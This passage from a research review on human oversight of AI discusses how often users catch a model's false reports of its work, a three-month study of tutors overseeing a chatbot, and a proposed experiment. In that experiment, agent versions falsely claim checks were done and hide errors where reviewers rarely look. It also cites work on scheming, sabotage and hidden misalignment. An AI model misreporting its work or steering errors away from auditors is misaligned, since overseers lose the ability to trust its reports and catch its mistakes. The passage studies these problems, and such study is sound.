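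| Pursuing ends of its own | Mainly model researchers, with security engineers limiting the damage | Trials of whether human auditors notice rare, deliberate sabotage | Results of tests for hidden misalignment, including how often the model noticed the test |

Misreporting shows why the two kinds of measurement belong together. If a model misreports its work in a share $r$ of jobs and users catch a share $d$ of the false reports, then the share of jobs with an undetected false report is

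$$r\,(1-d).$$

Suppose a model makes false reports on 20 of 1,000 jobs. If users catch 60 per cent of them in a laboratory but 20 per cent in a busy office, they miss 8 in the laboratory and 16 in the office. Training that halved the number of false reports would reduce the office figure to 8, and so would changes to the display and workload that raised the office catch rate to 60 per cent. A company that knew its model's misreporting rate and its users' catch rate could compare the costs of the two approaches.

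But the two rates may not be independent, because training may remove the clumsy false reports first and leave the convincing ones. If users then caught only 10 per cent of the remaining false reports, 9 would get through instead of 8. Researchers therefore have to remeasure the detection rate whenever the model changes.

OpenAI's test with the disabled search tool measured how often models failed to disclose a problem, without involving users. Shi and colleagues measured how often people detected one. People working without help recognised 89.7 per cent of detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two kinds of AI help. However, the unassisted group was very small, and all the raters were answering test questions. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an auditor at work may see output that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard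 to stay alert enough to catch the exception.

### A term of overseeing an AI tutor

Laboratory detection rates usually come from short sessions. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers could sign up for one or two hours in the first round, and Shi and colleagues planned sessions of about an hour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues instead followed people who oversaw an AI for three months as part of their jobs (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026).

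Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the chatbot should have behaved. There were 2,493 interactions during the term, and the tutors could skip most of them. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the team held workshops after six and twelve weeks.

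At the first workshop, tutors called the work "boring" and "tedious", and seven of the eight questioned whether their comments had any effect. They had good reason, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them to change the chatbot. The research team used the comments only once, in week nine, to revise the system prompt.

In the same week, the tutors got a new interface. It let them filter which conversations to review, discuss unusual ones with each other on a shared page, save conversations, message students and receive feedback on their comments. They liked the filter and the shared page. But at the second workshop all eight still had concerns about the impact of their work, which Faas and colleagues attribute to how the oversight worked rather than to the interface.

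The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. An interface can show tutors where their judgements differ, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge has to decide what the chatbot should do and take responsibility for that decision. This difficulty doesn't show up in laboratory studies because their tasks have known correct answers. Without an agreed standard, interface researchers would have no way to measure what share of errors an overseer catches, and so no figure to hand over.

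Whoever runs the model can help keep overseers motivated. If the tutors' comments had regularly changed the chatbot, and the tutors had seen how, they would have known that their work mattered. Learning from the chatbot's answers also motivated some tutors, but the more an overseer's judgement comes from the system, the less independent a check it provides.

Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and several things changed at once, so the study can't show which change made the difference. But it shows that a realistic test of oversight has to last long enough for people to get bored and start wondering whether anyone uses their work.

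### A joint experiment

An experiment has to vary both the model and the interface to separate their effects. Vishwarupe and colleagues varied both by running the same four prompts on three models, but no users took part. Shi and colleagues had human raters but a budget for only one model with each kind of help, so they can't tell which one caused a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a user study in which each participant tries four scaffolds in random order with the same model. It would measure whether the result meets requirements the user never stated, who notices and corrects mistakes, whether the user's confidence matches the system's accuracy, and whether the user can explain afterwards what the system did. These are good measures, but a study with one cooperative model can't show what happens when a model misleads its user.

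A joint experiment could use the clinic's task, with invented patients, and vary three things together:

- **Model disposition.** Three versions of the agent leave the same number of bad records. One reports honestly which checks it skipped, one falsely claims to have done them all, and one also puts its errors where reviewers rarely look.
- **Interface.** Participants see either the agent's summary alone or the summary with recorded evidence, including a list of expected checks that marks any the agent didn't run.
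- **User skill.** Half of the participants have experience with medical records and half are new to the work.

This makes twelve combinations. Participants would work for several weeks on batches that are mostly clean, and the main measures would be the share of bad batches they stop and the hours they spend. If no model could play the third version reliably, a person could play it instead, as Irving and Askell suggested.

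Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 190 independent judgements of bad batches to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new display raises the catch rate from 30 to 50 per cent. They would need about 700 to have the same chance of detecting that the display has this benefit with one version of the agent and none with another. To get 700, participants would have to review 35,000 batches if one in 50 is bad. If one in ten is bad, they would have to review 7,000, but errors would be more common than in many real jobs.

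The possible results have different implications:

- If recorded evidence helps about equally with all three versions, the interface can offset these kinds of misconduct at that workload. Companies should then adopt it without waiting for better models.
- If it helps with the first two versions but not the third, it works only as long as the agent doesn't choose errors to evade it. The clinic would need evidence about the agent's disposition before relying on the display.
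- If it helps only experienced staff, training users may achieve more than another redesign, and any safety claim should specify who the users are.
- If it helps in the first week but not in the last, the clinic should look at workload and motivation before changing the screen again.
- If the display makes little difference but the agent's honesty makes a large one, the money is better spent on the model.

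A model that researchers trained to misreport may differ from one that learns to do so by accident. Wen and colleagues' detector, for example, did not carry over from a deliberately sabotaged model to their other models. A good result would therefore apply most directly to the kinds of dishonesty in the experiment.

### Objections to dividing the work

Some problems could fall between the two fields. Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production, and they know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has had only a limited role in how developers build and release the most advanced systems.

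*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* answers part of this objection by assigning duties. Developers of agents build the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause for human input. Organisations that deploy the agents choose how closely to supervise each kind of action. When agents delegate to other agents, the operator of the layer that coordinates them keeps oversight coherent across the chain. This divides work among companies but doesn't settle who would run the joint experiment, which a public body could do. The UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project was funding 60 projects, with total funding of £27 million, and the institute's research agenda already includes trials with human auditors.

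Wang and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that interface improvements will become obsolete as models improve. First, agents often succeeded on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, but their changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions. A more capable agent can therefore still leave people more to read. Second, when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, so somebody has to check that they capture what the user wanted. Individual designs can still lose their value, as Jain and colleagues' display of evidence did once raters had practice.

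The objection about commercial incentives is harder to answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that relies partly on ordinary human oversight of AI used inside the company. The reviewers counter that economic pressure favours weaker oversight, that review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as AI output, and that people check AI work less as they come to trust it. If AI also helps write the monitoring and logging software, the safeguards depend on the systems they are meant to monitor.

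Companies measure their products in use, but Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that clicks, speed, retention and completed tasks reflect the company's goals. A product could score well on all of these even if its users check nothing. Their reporting template would at least show when a company hadn't measured whether its product helps users check. The Singapore document recommends that developers relax approval requirements only when data on an agent's performance justify it. Neither proposal removes the incentive to cut checking. Laws can push companies the other way, and Faas and colleagues note that the EU AI Act may require human oversight when AI helps grade students. They also warn that a legal duty doesn't make oversight effective, since an overseer can routinely approve everything.

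Critics say alignment research neglects the people AI affects now. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* describes the field as mostly concerned with hypothetical future systems. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that the field is poorly equipped to address harm that is "widespread, concrete, and acute", and that much of the work amounts to building a product people will pay for.

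Work on human oversight is less open to the first criticism, because much of it concerns current products. Jain and colleagues tested sentences that Gemini had written for real users, and Faas and colleagues studied a chatbot students were using for coursework. A display that helps people catch a current model's false reports is useful whether or not a future model schemes.

The Gradient's criticism is harder to dismiss, because a division of labour built around the user can overlook everyone else. On the statistics course, both the chatbot and its oversight affected the students, who had agreed to let tutors read their conversations without names attached. Tutors wanted closer contact with the students, but Faas and colleagues warn that this would make individual students more visible to the people overseeing the chatbot, and that designers have to weigh the tutors' needs against the students'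 privacy.
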